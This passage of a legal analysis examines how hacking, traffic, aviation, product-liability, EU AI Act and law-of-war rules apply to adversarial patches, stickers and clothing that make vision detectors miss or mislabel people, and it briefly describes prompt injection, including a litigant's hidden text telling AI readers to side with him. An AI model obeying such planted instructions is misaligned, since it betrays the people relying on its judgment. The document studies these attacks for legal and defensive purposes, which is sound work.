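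A 2023 ruling defined the things transmitted as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". A patch does make a detector do something, but the wearer sends nothing, because the operator's camera takes the picture and passes it on. The closest comparison is text that an attacker hides on a web page for a chatbot to find. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar note that the innocent user who asks the chatbot to read the page is arguably the one who transmits the text, which is a reason to limit the attacker's liability. Mitra, by contrast, broadcast his signals himself. A prosecutor could reply that the Act also covers *causing* a transmission, but in that sense everyone who walks past the camera causes one.

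In *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), a judge also suggested that "information" in this list means something technical, like the code and commands beside it. The case concerned students who planned a talk on riding Boston's subway for free, and it settled before any ruling on the point.

The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a union had flooded a company with calls and emails, and an appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it diminishes the victim's ability to use a system. A prosecutor could argue that a patch does this too. But a hiding attack leaves the detector's weights and stored data unchanged, and the detector usually still reports everyone else. It produces the output that its weights give for that picture. If causing a detector to miss one person were damage, hiding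 from the camera behind a pillar would be damage too. SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg* reports a similar view from speakers at a Black Hat talk, who thought that only poisoning, which corrupts what a system learns, would count as damage.

Some patterns come closer to unlawful interference. The type of patch that Schack and colleagues tested suppresses detections across the whole picture, so it could hide other people as well. Clothes printed with number plates can leave false entries in a database, which affects the integrity of its data. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar consider damage more likely when an effect lasts or reaches other users.

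The damage must also be unauthorised and intentional. An operator can authorise a test on its own detector, but has no general power to approve or forbid clothing on a public street. A shop can ban patterned jumpers, but a customer who ignores the ban is trespassing on the premises, not in the shop's computer. Someone who bought a shirt for its colours does not intend any damage. Someone who wants the detector to miss them intends an error, so the question is again whether an error counts as damage. The Act also punishes attempts, and Calo and colleagues ask whether a person who wears anti-surveillance make-up all day is attempting an offence in every place they visit.

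Under the current text of section 1030, intentional damage is a misdemeanor unless a factor such as losses of $5,000 or a threat to public safety makes it a felony. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Computing a patch might count as using AI, but an order about priorities cannot widen the offence.

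### Britain and the European Union

Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers any unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", so it requires neither access nor a transmission. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must either intend to impair a computer, a program, access to data or the reliability of data, or be reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

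Wearing a pattern to affect a camera's software could be an act in relation to a computer. Whether the act is unauthorised is a harder question. An act is unauthorised unless someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done has consented to it. Read literally, this rule would require everyone who passes a street camera to have permission, so a court would probably say that the operator consents by pointing the camera at a street.

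Such consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server agrees to receive ordinary emails but not emails sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a camera operator likewise agrees to film only ordinary clothes. However, unlike a server's owner, who can decide which emails to accept, a camera operator has no right to decide what people wear in the street. The wearer could also say that they didn't know they needed permission, and the prosecution would have to disprove this.

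Patterns that create false records again carry more legal risk than hiding patches, which add no record when they work. In 2002, the High Court held that making a computer record a message as coming from someone who had not sent it impaired the reliability of the computer's data.

In the EU, Article 4 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and without right seriously hinders or interrupts an information system by acts such as inputting, transmitting, altering or suppressing computer data. States may exempt minor cases. Causing a city's cameras to miss one pedestrian is hardly a serious hindrance to the system.

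The Directive takes effect through national laws, which can be narrower or broader. Germany's offence of computer sabotage defines data as only what is stored or transmitted in a form people cannot directly perceive. People can see the blots on Weckert's shirt, so the shirt itself is not data under German law, and data exist only once the camera has photographed it.

| Question | US: CFAA transmission offence | UK: section 3 | EU: Article 4 |
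|---|---|---|---|
| What must the person do? | Cause a transmission of a program, information, code or command | Any act in relation to a computer | Input, transmit, alter or suppress data, or similar |
| What must happen to the system? | Damage, unless charged as an attempt | Nothing, if the person intended or risked impairment | Serious hindrance or interruption |
| Who can authorise it? | The computer's owner or operator | Whoever is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide | The system's owner or another right holder |
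| What state of mind? | Knowing transmission, intended damage | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness | Intent |
| Main obstacle for a worn hiding patch | The camera sends the picture, and the detector is unharmed | Clothing in the street needs no operator's consent | One missed person is not a serious hindrance |

A hacking charge over a worn patch therefore looks weak in all three systems, though this is least certain in Britain because the law's wording is so broad. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that legislators should expand the CFAA because the current law fits planted instructions poorly. A loosely worded expansion could also cover clothes with adversarial patches.

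Misleading inputs can also lead to punishment under rules that don't mention hacking. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid white text in his court filings telling any AI that read them to agree with him. In August 2026, without needing to decide whether the text had hacked anything, the judge found that he had breached the duty of good faith that applies to every filing and withdrew his right to file electronically.

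### A sticker on a stop sign

The law on road signs works the same way. In California, section 21464 of the Vehicle Code forbids defacing an official traffic sign, or attaching any material to it, without lawful authority. Many other states have similar bans. The offence is complete when the sticker goes on the sign, so prosecutors don't have to show that software misread it. This matters because such stickers often fail, as most did in the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues on commercial cars.

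In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 covers anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, interferes with traffic equipment or puts something on a road. The maximum sentence is seven years. The danger must be obvious to a reasonable person, which could be hard to prove if people can still read the sign. But the court must also take into account anything the accused knew, so an engineer who designed a sticker to defeat cars' cameras could not argue that an ordinary driver would have missed the danger.

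Many American states also punish reckless endangerment, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk with other people's lives or safety. This offence does depend on how dangerous the sticker was, so evidence that no car on that road used the targeted detector would help the defence. A sticker that made the sign hard for people to read would be dangerous regardless of which detectors the cars used.

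If someone dies, the charge can be manslaughter. In 1997, a Florida jury convicted three young people of manslaughter after three teenagers died at a junction with a missing stop sign. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001 because of the prosecutor's closing argument. The charge itself did not depend on how a driver or a car detects signs.

The law on false signs is less settled. California bans displaying unofficial signs that imitate or resemble official ones in view of a highway. The ban clearly covers a printed fake stop sign. A poster that people see as abstract art but a detector classifies as a stop sign may not "resemble" one in the ordinary sense, so prosecutors would probably charge endangerment instead.

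### Painted drones and drones that crash

Many drones must identify themselves by radio, which paint does not affect. Under part 89 of the US aviation regulations, any drone that must be registered has to broadcast its identity, position, altitude and speed from take-off to shutdown, as well as the location of either the pilot's controls or the take-off point. Drones must be registered if they weigh more than 250 g or are flown for anything but recreation. The EU has required similar broadcasts from many drones since 2024. Britain began to require them from most newly certified models in January 2026 and plans to extend this to many older ones in 2028.

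A drone covered in a computed pattern can therefore comply, as long as it broadcasts and its registration number remains legible on the outside. Switching off the transmitter breaks the rule whatever the drone looks like. The pilot or an observer must normally keep the drone in sight, and a pattern that fools only software does not prevent this. The pattern would matter legally if the pilot used it to help commit another offence, such as flying drugs into a prison.

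Bringing down someone else's drone is much riskier. Xie and colleagues designed a patterned umbrella that draws a tracking drone towards the person holding it. They describe possible uses such as catching a stalker's drone with a net and examining its flight logs. American law treats drones as aircraft, and wilfully damaging, destroying or disabling a civil aircraft used in interstate air commerce carries up to 20 years in prison under section 32 of the federal criminal code. A Florida man who shot down a sheriff's drone in 2021 pleaded guilty to a federal charge of damaging an aircraft.

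Arguing that the drone flew into the umbrella by itself is unlikely to help someone who opened the umbrella to cause a crash. Criminal law has long treated deceptive signals as a way of causing damage. Another federal statute, for example, sets a minimum of ten years in prison for showing a false light to lure a ship into danger. Intent would be harder to prove against someone who only wanted the drone to lose track of them. Drawing a drone closer without harming it is probably not damage, although catching it in a net could count as disabling it or taking it unlawfully. Rules against radio jamming do not apply because an umbrella does not transmit radio signals.

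Someone followed by a stalker could argue self-defence or necessity, but would have to explain why going indoors or calling the police was not enough. In 2015, a Kentucky judge dismissed state charges against a man who had shot down a drone over his property. That decision does not bind other courts, and it did not concern the federal aircraft law. In England, a person could be charged with criminal damage, but would have a defence if they had a lawful excuse.

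### Obstruction and harsher sentences

Obstruction laws require more than making police work less convenient. In England, wilfully obstructing an officer is an offence, but people have no general duty to help the police. In *Bastable v Little* (1907), a man who warned drivers of a speed trap was not guilty, because there was no evidence that they were speeding. In *Betts v Stevens* (1910), the defendant was guilty because the drivers he warned were already speeding. By analogy, a lookout who lends a burglar a patterned coat helps conceal an offence, unlike a commuter who hides from a camera.

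Perverting the course of justice is a far more serious offence. In 2018, an English court jailed a driver for eight months after he used a laser jammer against police speed cameras and later threw it into a river. The offence depends on the act's tendency and purpose, not its technology, so wearing a pattern to defeat enforcement cameras while committing an offence could lead to the same charge, even though a patch doesn't send out a signal as a jammer does.

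The U.S. federal offence of falsifying records covers anyone who alters, destroys or conceals a record or certain objects in order to obstruct an investigation. A patch prevents a detector from making a record but does not alter an existing one. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited the objects covered to those used to record or preserve information, which excludes a shirt bearing a patch. Destroying the shirt after a burglary could still be evidence tampering under other laws.

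A disguise can also raise the penalty for another crime. Florida moves an offence up one grade if the offender wore a hood, mask or "other device" that concealed their identity. A patch on the chest would probably not count because it leaves the face visible, but glasses or make-up that changed the face might. Judges elsewhere can treat a specially prepared pattern as a sign of planning, which often lengthens the sentence.

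### What protects researchers

Research is legally safest when it uses the researcher's own equipment. Someone who computes a patch on an open-source detector and shows it to their own camera needs nobody else's permission, but if the camera sends its pictures to the manufacturer's servers, the test also involves the manufacturer's computers. Testing a sticker on one's own sign on closed private ground avoids the laws on official signs, and using volunteers who know the risk avoids most questions of endangerment.

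Extracting a detector from a purchased camera also raises a copyright issue, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks. Regulators exempt good-faith security research, but only on devices that the researcher acquired lawfully or whose owner has agreed to the research. The exemption does not protect researchers from liability under other laws, including the CFAA.

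The CFAA has no research exemption. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that *Van Buren* reduced the risk for many kinds of research, but that it is still unclear how the Act applies to attacks on AI. Since May 2022, a Justice Department policy quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) has directed federal prosecutors to decline cases in which the accused carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make the type of device studied, or its users, safer. A laboratory that reports a weakness to a camera maker fits this description better than a shop that sells patterns for evading the camera. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar point out that the department could change the policy at any time. The policy also does not stop companies from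 suing.

Telling a manufacturer before publication, as Xie and colleagues did, is evidence of good faith but gives no immunity. In the United States, free speech law partly protects publishing a pattern or the code behind it. Courts there treat source code as expression but allow more regulation of what the code does. The judge's remarks in the Boston subway case suggest that a talk about a weakness is not itself a "transmission".

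Researchers can also consult *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), which explains the main American rules to engineers without legal training and warns that existing law may protect AI systems less than their makers expect. Sunoo Park and Kendra Albert's *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* covers hacking, copyright and contract law more broadly. Neither replaces a lawyer's advice on a particular test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to pursue good-faith testers, and more than 350 other researchers and experts signed a letter calling for such protection.

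In Europe, legal protection for testing also depends largely on permission and intent. The preamble to the EU Directive excludes people who act without criminal intent from criminal liability, such as a tester hired by a company to probe its own system. Section 3 of the British Act contains no defence for research, so a researcher who tests a pattern on another organisation's cameras should get that organisation's written consent first.

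## What the law asks of those who build and run detectors

Rules on masks, number plates and hacking apply to the person who uses a pattern. Legislators can instead require the maker of a detector to build one that withstands such patterns, and that duty applies whatever the wearer intended. The European Union has done this in Article 15 of its AI Act, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most cameras that only detect people probably fall outside that class.

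### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. The systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Printed patches fit the Act's description of adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the maker's technical measures must deal with "where appropriate".

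The Act requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, not immunity to every attack. These measures may detect or respond to attacks as well as prevent them, so a system that sends low-confidence boxes to a human reviewer could comply even if some patterns still worked on it.

Someone who buys a patterned shirt for its colours is not trying to fool a detector, so the rule on attacks may not cover that case. It is probably covered by another paragraph of Article 15, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. That paragraph lists backup systems as one solution. A thermal camera beside an ordinary one would be an example.

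Article 15 does not define how much resilience is enough, and requires the Commission only to encourage benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares these duties with the machine-learning literature and identifies difficulties in applying them. Article 13 does require the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker has tested, along with any known circumstances that could lower them. A maker who knows that a published cloth pattern defeats its detector would have to tell the buyer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

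### Which detectors are high-risk

Under the Act, a use is high-risk only if Annex III lists it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. They are not binding, but according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), regulators are likely to use them as a benchmark.

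The list includes remote biometric identification, which means establishing who people are, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Face recognition on a street camera is the standard example. If a person detector finds people so that another program can compare their faces with a watch list, then under the draft the two programs would count as one high-risk system.

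A camera that follows someone by a red scarf or a blue jacket uses no biometric data, so the draft leaves it out. The draft also excludes number-plate readers that police use to locate a vehicle, and supermarket cameras that only recognise products. A camera that counts pedestrians or cars falls even more clearly outside the list. The police cameras at Kotbusser Tor in Berlin are probably outside it too, as long as the software doesn't identify people, infer their emotions or profile them.

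The same detector can become high-risk when it is used in a different place. At a border, the list covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, so software that reports only that somebody is there can qualify. On roads, the draft includes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and one that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, but only if a national government has designated the operator as critical. The maker of the bridge system would have to consider inputs such as a patterned wrap that hides a lorry from the camera.

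A detector inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and product-safety law requires an outside assessment of the product. The European Commission considers a false negative, such as a missed person, a failure that can make a component safety-relevant. Its examples include a camera that stops a factory robot when someone comes near, and obstacle detection in lift doors.

In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules. Cars and aircraft were already in this group, so Article 15 does not directly bind the maker of a car's pedestrian detector, even though failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal.

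### When the duties start

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Detector | Does Article 15 apply? | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition on a street camera | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that detects people for border control | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Traffic-light control by a designated critical operator | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
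| Obstacle detection in lift doors | Yes, if the lift needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Person detection around a factory robot | Through the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | Only through future vehicle rules | No date in the amendment |
| People counter or shelf camera | Probably not | – |

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless the maker later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore keep using a face recognition system from 2026 for more than three years before its maker had to meet Article 15.

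### Standards that are still drafts

A maker can show compliance by following a harmonised European standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators presume that the system meets the matching legal requirement only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as covering quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, so it does not set tests for patches. The most relevant draft here is prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, which the two bodies sent to their members for comment in May 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German standards institute DIN, the draft covers adversarial examples and gives criteria for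 judging whether a countermeasure is adequate. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still in development, along with a standard on evaluating computer vision.

Writing AI standards faster may reduce scrutiny of them. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive consultation and defers comments to the next version. If the bodies apply it to prEN 18282, an objection that its tests ignore adaptive attacks might not change the first edition. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the bodies write these standards, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

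Makers can also comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products in general. That Act's preamble mentions adversarial attacks among the risks to assess, but most of its requirements concern conventional security, such as safe default settings and updates. If a regulator accepted such compliance without asking about adversarial patterns, makers would have little duty to defend against them.

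### Guidance and advertising rules in the United States

The United States has no general law that requires detectors to withstand adversarial patterns. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life. It discusses defences against evasion such as adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which combines the results from many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification (which proves mathematically how a network behaves within set limits). It also warns that these methods can reduce accuracy or need a lot of computation. NIST sets no pass mark, but buyers can use its terms in a contract, for instance by asking a vendor for recall figures under white-box and black-box hiding attacks with printed patterns.

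American consumer law punishes false claims. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes weapons scanners used at school entrances, of overstating what its AI could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A camera vendor who advertised a detector as immune to adversarial clothing would risk similar action.

### Vehicle rules

UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system. They must assess the risks to each vehicle type, monitor attacks on cars in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The United States does not apply the regulation.

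It is unclear whether a patterned shirt counts as a cyber threat under the regulation. An annex lists threats that include manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The magnet acts on the vehicle's own hardware, whereas a shirt changes only the scene before the camera. But manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", and an approval authority could reasonably ask about stickers and clothing as part of that assessment.

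ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, comes closer to the problem because it covers safety rather than attacks. Engineers who follow it set safety requirements for an AI component, choose data and tests to match, and argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They would have to consider pedestrians the detector misses, whether or not anyone caused the miss on purpose.

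The EU also requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians. The approval tests use a standard dummy in plain clothes, so a car can pass them and still fail to detect somebody in a patterned shirt.

### A pedestrian in a patterned shirt

Suppose a driver is looking at a phone when the car's driver-assistance system fails to detect a pedestrian in a patterned shirt. The car does not brake, and it injures the pedestrian.

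The driver is the easiest person to hold responsible. Drivers using driver-assistance systems must keep watching the road, and anyone watching would have seen the pedestrian in the shirt. In many European countries the pedestrian would claim from the car's insurer, which could then try to recover money from the manufacturer. Criminal liability also tends to fall on the person in the car. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, its safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

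The manufacturer can be liable as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A car is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the injured person does not have to prove negligence.

The manufacturer would argue that no detector finds everyone, that such shirts are rare and that the system only assists the driver. The pedestrian could reply that researchers have published these patterns since 2019 and shops sell them, so the weakness was discoverable. Her lawyers might also show that a rival car with radar would have stopped. If the manufacturer withheld the recordings that a court had ordered it to disclose, the court would presume a defect.

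Her lawyers and the manufacturer would need to know whether the shirt caused the miss. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 11 m to stop under hard braking on a dry road, not counting any delay before it brakes. The shirt that Xu and colleagues tested worked well only within 4 m, so a similar shirt would poorly explain a failure to brake in time at that speed. At 30 km/h the braking distance is about 4 m, so the shirt could matter. A car's camera may resolve a pattern from farther away than the camera in their test did. Engineers could check whether the shirt caused the miss by replaying the recording with a plain shirt edited in.

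Juries in the United States often divide responsibility. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using Tesla's Autopilot system killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury assigned the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone.

### Whether the wearer's choice matters

No general rule requires pedestrians to be visible to software, but injured people can lose part of their compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the injury. Under the new Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's fault, but it may not reduce the manufacturer's liability because someone else contributed. If a prankster stuck a patch on a pedestrian's back, the pedestrian could still recover in full from the manufacturer.

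National law decides whether a pedestrian who chose to wear an adversarial shirt was at fault. French road-accident law is the most generous, since an adult pedestrian normally loses compensation only for an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. If the driver was distracted, the shirt would not be the sole cause. English courts reduce damages in proportion to responsibility. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal suggested a 25% cut for a car occupant whose injuries a seat belt would have prevented. A seat belt is a weak comparison for the shirt, because its purpose is common knowledge and few people know that a shirt can keep a car from detecting them. Virginia is among the few American states where a pedestrian's own negligence can defeat a negligence claim.

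The wearer's reason for buying the shirt would be evidence of what she knew. A buyer who liked its colours could hardly have foreseen the risk, but one who wanted to avoid police cameras knew that it might fool a detector. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would have thought of cars. Britain's Highway Code advises pedestrians to wear something bright in poor daylight, and such a shirt follows that advice as far as human drivers are concerned. A wearer who stepped in front of a car to demonstrate the shirt would have a much weaker claim.

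Someone who sells a shirt advertised as invisible to AI without a warning about cars could also face a claim, because the shirt may lack the safety that buyers are entitled to expect.

### Safer crossings and easier tracking

A detector that finds pedestrians in any clothing will also find people trying to avoid surveillance. Adversarial training enabled Faster R-CNN to find people in AdvTexture clothes. A carmaker could use this training to prevent deaths, and a camera vendor could use it to detect demonstrators wearing those clothes.

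Article 15 does not resolve this conflict. It requires robustness of face recognition, the kind of surveillance that many wearers most want to avoid, but does not directly require it of cars. There is good reason to require it of face recognition, because a weak system can also mistake an innocent person for a suspect. But robustness also makes it harder for a demonstrator to avoid a lawful system that they consider oppressive.

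Legislators can separate the use of detectors in cars from their use in surveillance by regulating what happens after detection. A car only has to detect somebody in the road for a few seconds, without a name or a permanent record, whereas a surveillance system is useful to the police largely because it keeps records or identifies people. Limits on storage and identification, such as those in data-protection law and the AI Act's rules on police face recognition, would therefore reduce pedestrians' safety very little. The separation is incomplete in practice because cars store video too, and American police have used warrants to obtain recordings from driverless cars.

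Clothing designers could also reduce the danger by testing their patterns on open-source detectors trained on driving footage and dropping any pattern that hides the wearer. This would remove the patterns most likely to put a wearer at risk, but it would not guarantee safety around commercial cars, because designers cannot inspect those cars' software.

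## Armed conflict and export control

The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to hide from an enemy's detectors. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of that law. Its examples include camouflage and decoys. The stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine are a ruse in this sense, whether or not they work.

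The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender in order to shoot and using a red cross to get within range. If soldiers learned that white flags were often traps, they would stop respecting them. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol and dispute how much harm an act must cause to violate its ban.

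### Who counts as the attacker

When a detector guides a weapon, a pattern can change whom the weapon shoots, which raises harder questions. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Jonathan Kwik, 2024) examines which side is the attacker in such cases.

Under the law of armed conflict, an attack is an act of violence against the enemy, so most of the "hiding attacks" described by computer scientists are not attacks in the legal sense. An attacker must aim only at combatants and military objects, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take feasible precautions such as verifying the target. A side that is not attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

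With older countermeasures, the attacker is usually easy to identify. If smoke makes a laser-guided bomb miss and hit a house, the side that dropped the bomb is still the attacker. If a hacker takes over a drone and fires its missiles, the hacker is the attacker. An adversarial patch falls between these cases. Its maker changes what the software detects but doesn't steer the weapon, and the weapon's owner launches it without knowing that the software will be wrong. Each side can claim that the other was in control, so neither might assess the risk to civilians.

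The Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by international experts, covers partial control over hacked weapons. According to Kwik, its commentary holds a person who interferes with a weapon responsible as an attacker if they direct it at targets of their choice, or intend it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, they may breach the duty of constant care, but the weapon's owner remains the attacker.

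### Five strategies

Kwik sorts patterns by what their designer wants the weapon to do. A false positive is the detection of a target that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to detect a real one. The table uses his categories.

| Strategy | Aim | What the pattern's author knows or intends | Is the pattern an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Make the weapon fire on its owner's forces | Intends harm to those forces, may also expect harm to civilians | Yes |
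| Civilian false positive | Make the weapon fire on civilians | Intends harm to civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Make the weapon waste shots on anything else | Does not seek harm to anyone in particular, but may know or suspect that it will follow | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | Make the weapon miss the author's forces | Neither intends nor expects the weapon to harm anyone | No, though a broader reading is possible |
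| Random drop | Make the weapon less accurate in any way | May suspect that harm will follow, but cannot predict it | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Agnostic false positives have a precedent in the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to have homes destroyed. An attack that randomly lowers a detector's accuracy can succeed without causing any particular error, because an army that no longer trusts a weapon may withdraw it.

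Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual by treating whoever made the pattern as the attacker even if they only foresee indiscriminate fire. He reasons that the weapon's owner often cannot detect the manipulation in advance, so civilians would lose the protection of the attacker's duties unless the pattern's maker bore them. This argument is strongest for changes too faint to see. Printed patches are usually conspicuous, so a soldier watching the video could notice one. But an autonomous gun may have nobody watching, and a person who sees an odd pattern on a bag cannot tell how it will affect the software.

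Foreseeability also depends on how much the pattern's designer knows about the weapon. A shirt pattern optimized against one detector may not affect another, so an army that has never examined the enemy's software can predict little. Testing the pattern on a captured weapon lets an army predict much more, and therefore gives it more responsibility under Kwik's scheme. This could discourage testing, although harm can be *reasonably* foreseeable even to an army that chose not to test.

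Delay also makes harm harder to foresee. Kwik gives the example of someone who tampers with a weapon's training data so that the weapon will fire more readily when its owner uses it a month later. The owner decides where and when to use it, so the saboteur cannot realistically estimate the civilian harm. A worn or printed pattern usually takes effect in a place its maker knows, which makes the harm easier to foresee.

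### A patch that hides a soldier

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, describes soldiers with patches on their uniforms who walk up to an autonomous tank and destroy it. The tank's failure to detect them is a false negative, and the natural comparison is camouflage. The soldiers do not use the patches to claim legal protection, and people can still recognise them as soldiers by their uniforms.

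Some lawyers define hostile acts more broadly, to include anything that seriously harms the enemy's military capacity. On that view, a very effective hiding patch could be an attack even though it makes the weapon less violent. Kwik thinks this would change little in practice, since soldiers using the patch could easily meet an attacker's duties when it adds almost no risk to civilians.

That is true of a patch that hides only its wearer, but the type that Schack and colleagues tested can hide other people too. If an autonomous weapon counts the civilians near its target and holds fire when there are too many, a patch that removed those civilians from the count could cause it to fire on a crowd. An army that foresaw this would be in much the same position as someone who creates an agnostic false positive, even though it only wanted to hide.

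### Soldiers who register as Red Cross staff

In another of Kwik's cases, soldiers wear sunglasses with a pattern that makes the tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The tank holds its fire, as it would if it had not detected them, but in this case the reason is that its software treats them as legally protected.

Article 37 covers acts that lead an enemy "to believe" that a protection applies. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read this as meaning a human enemy, because a machine only executes its programming and holds no beliefs. He saw a stronger case for perfidy if a soldier supervising the weapon cancels a strike because of the false label, since the pattern has then deceived a person.

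Two years later he took the opposite position in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), written with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei. It opens with a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical identification codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill and injure the defenders. The three lawyers argue that this counts as reliance on the signal, because the software followed the law on its owner's behalf. They apply the same reasoning to crafted inputs with no visible emblem, such as a pattern that looks like noise but that the software associates with medical vehicles.

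The more carefully an army designs its weapons to respect protected people, the easier those weapons are to exploit. The best argument for prohibiting such exploitation is that allowing it would give armies a reason to make their weapons ignore medical signals, which would put real ambulances at greater risk.

The wording of the law is an obstacle, especially in a criminal trial. The International Criminal Court's definition of treacherous killing or wounding requires the accused to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and the court's statute forbids extending crimes by analogy. Under the purpose-based reading, a state could therefore breach Article 37 without any of its soldiers being guilty of that crime. Prosecutors might still argue that the persons deceived were the commanders who relied on the software.

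The sunglasses case faces another difficulty, because Article 37 requires that the deception lead to death, injury or capture. Soldiers who destroy an empty tank, or who use the false label only to retreat, do not meet that requirement. Separate rules prohibit misuse of the red cross emblem even if nobody is injured, but a computed pattern on sunglasses may not look like a red cross to anyone.

### When the author cannot see the label

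The soldiers cannot see the tank's screen. They may know only that the tank does not shoot at people wearing the sunglasses, not whether its software reports the wearers as medics, as civilians or not at all. Some of the patches that Thys and colleagues computed did produce accidental labels of this kind.

Kwik distinguishes an author who aims for a protected label from one who does not care which label results, and considers intent much easier to establish in the first case. The 2026 article likewise limits perfidy to deliberate deception. An accidental Red Cross label would therefore probably not be perfidious. If the soldiers later captured a tank, discovered the label and kept wearing the sunglasses to get within shooting range, the deception would be much harder to call accidental.

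The program that computed the pattern could be good evidence of intent. A loss function that only lowers the detector's score for "soldier" suggests that the author wanted to hide, whereas one that also raises the score for "medical staff" shows that the author chose a protected label. Raising the score for a chosen label is also much harder than lowering the score for the true one, as Na and colleagues found in their shop-shelf tests.

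Kwik also considers a pattern that makes software falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the enemy calls off an attack as disproportionate. Using real civilians in this way is human shielding, which is a war crime. His first instinct is that using invented civilians is not human shielding, because the pattern puts nobody in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could argue either side.

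### Turtles that register as rifles

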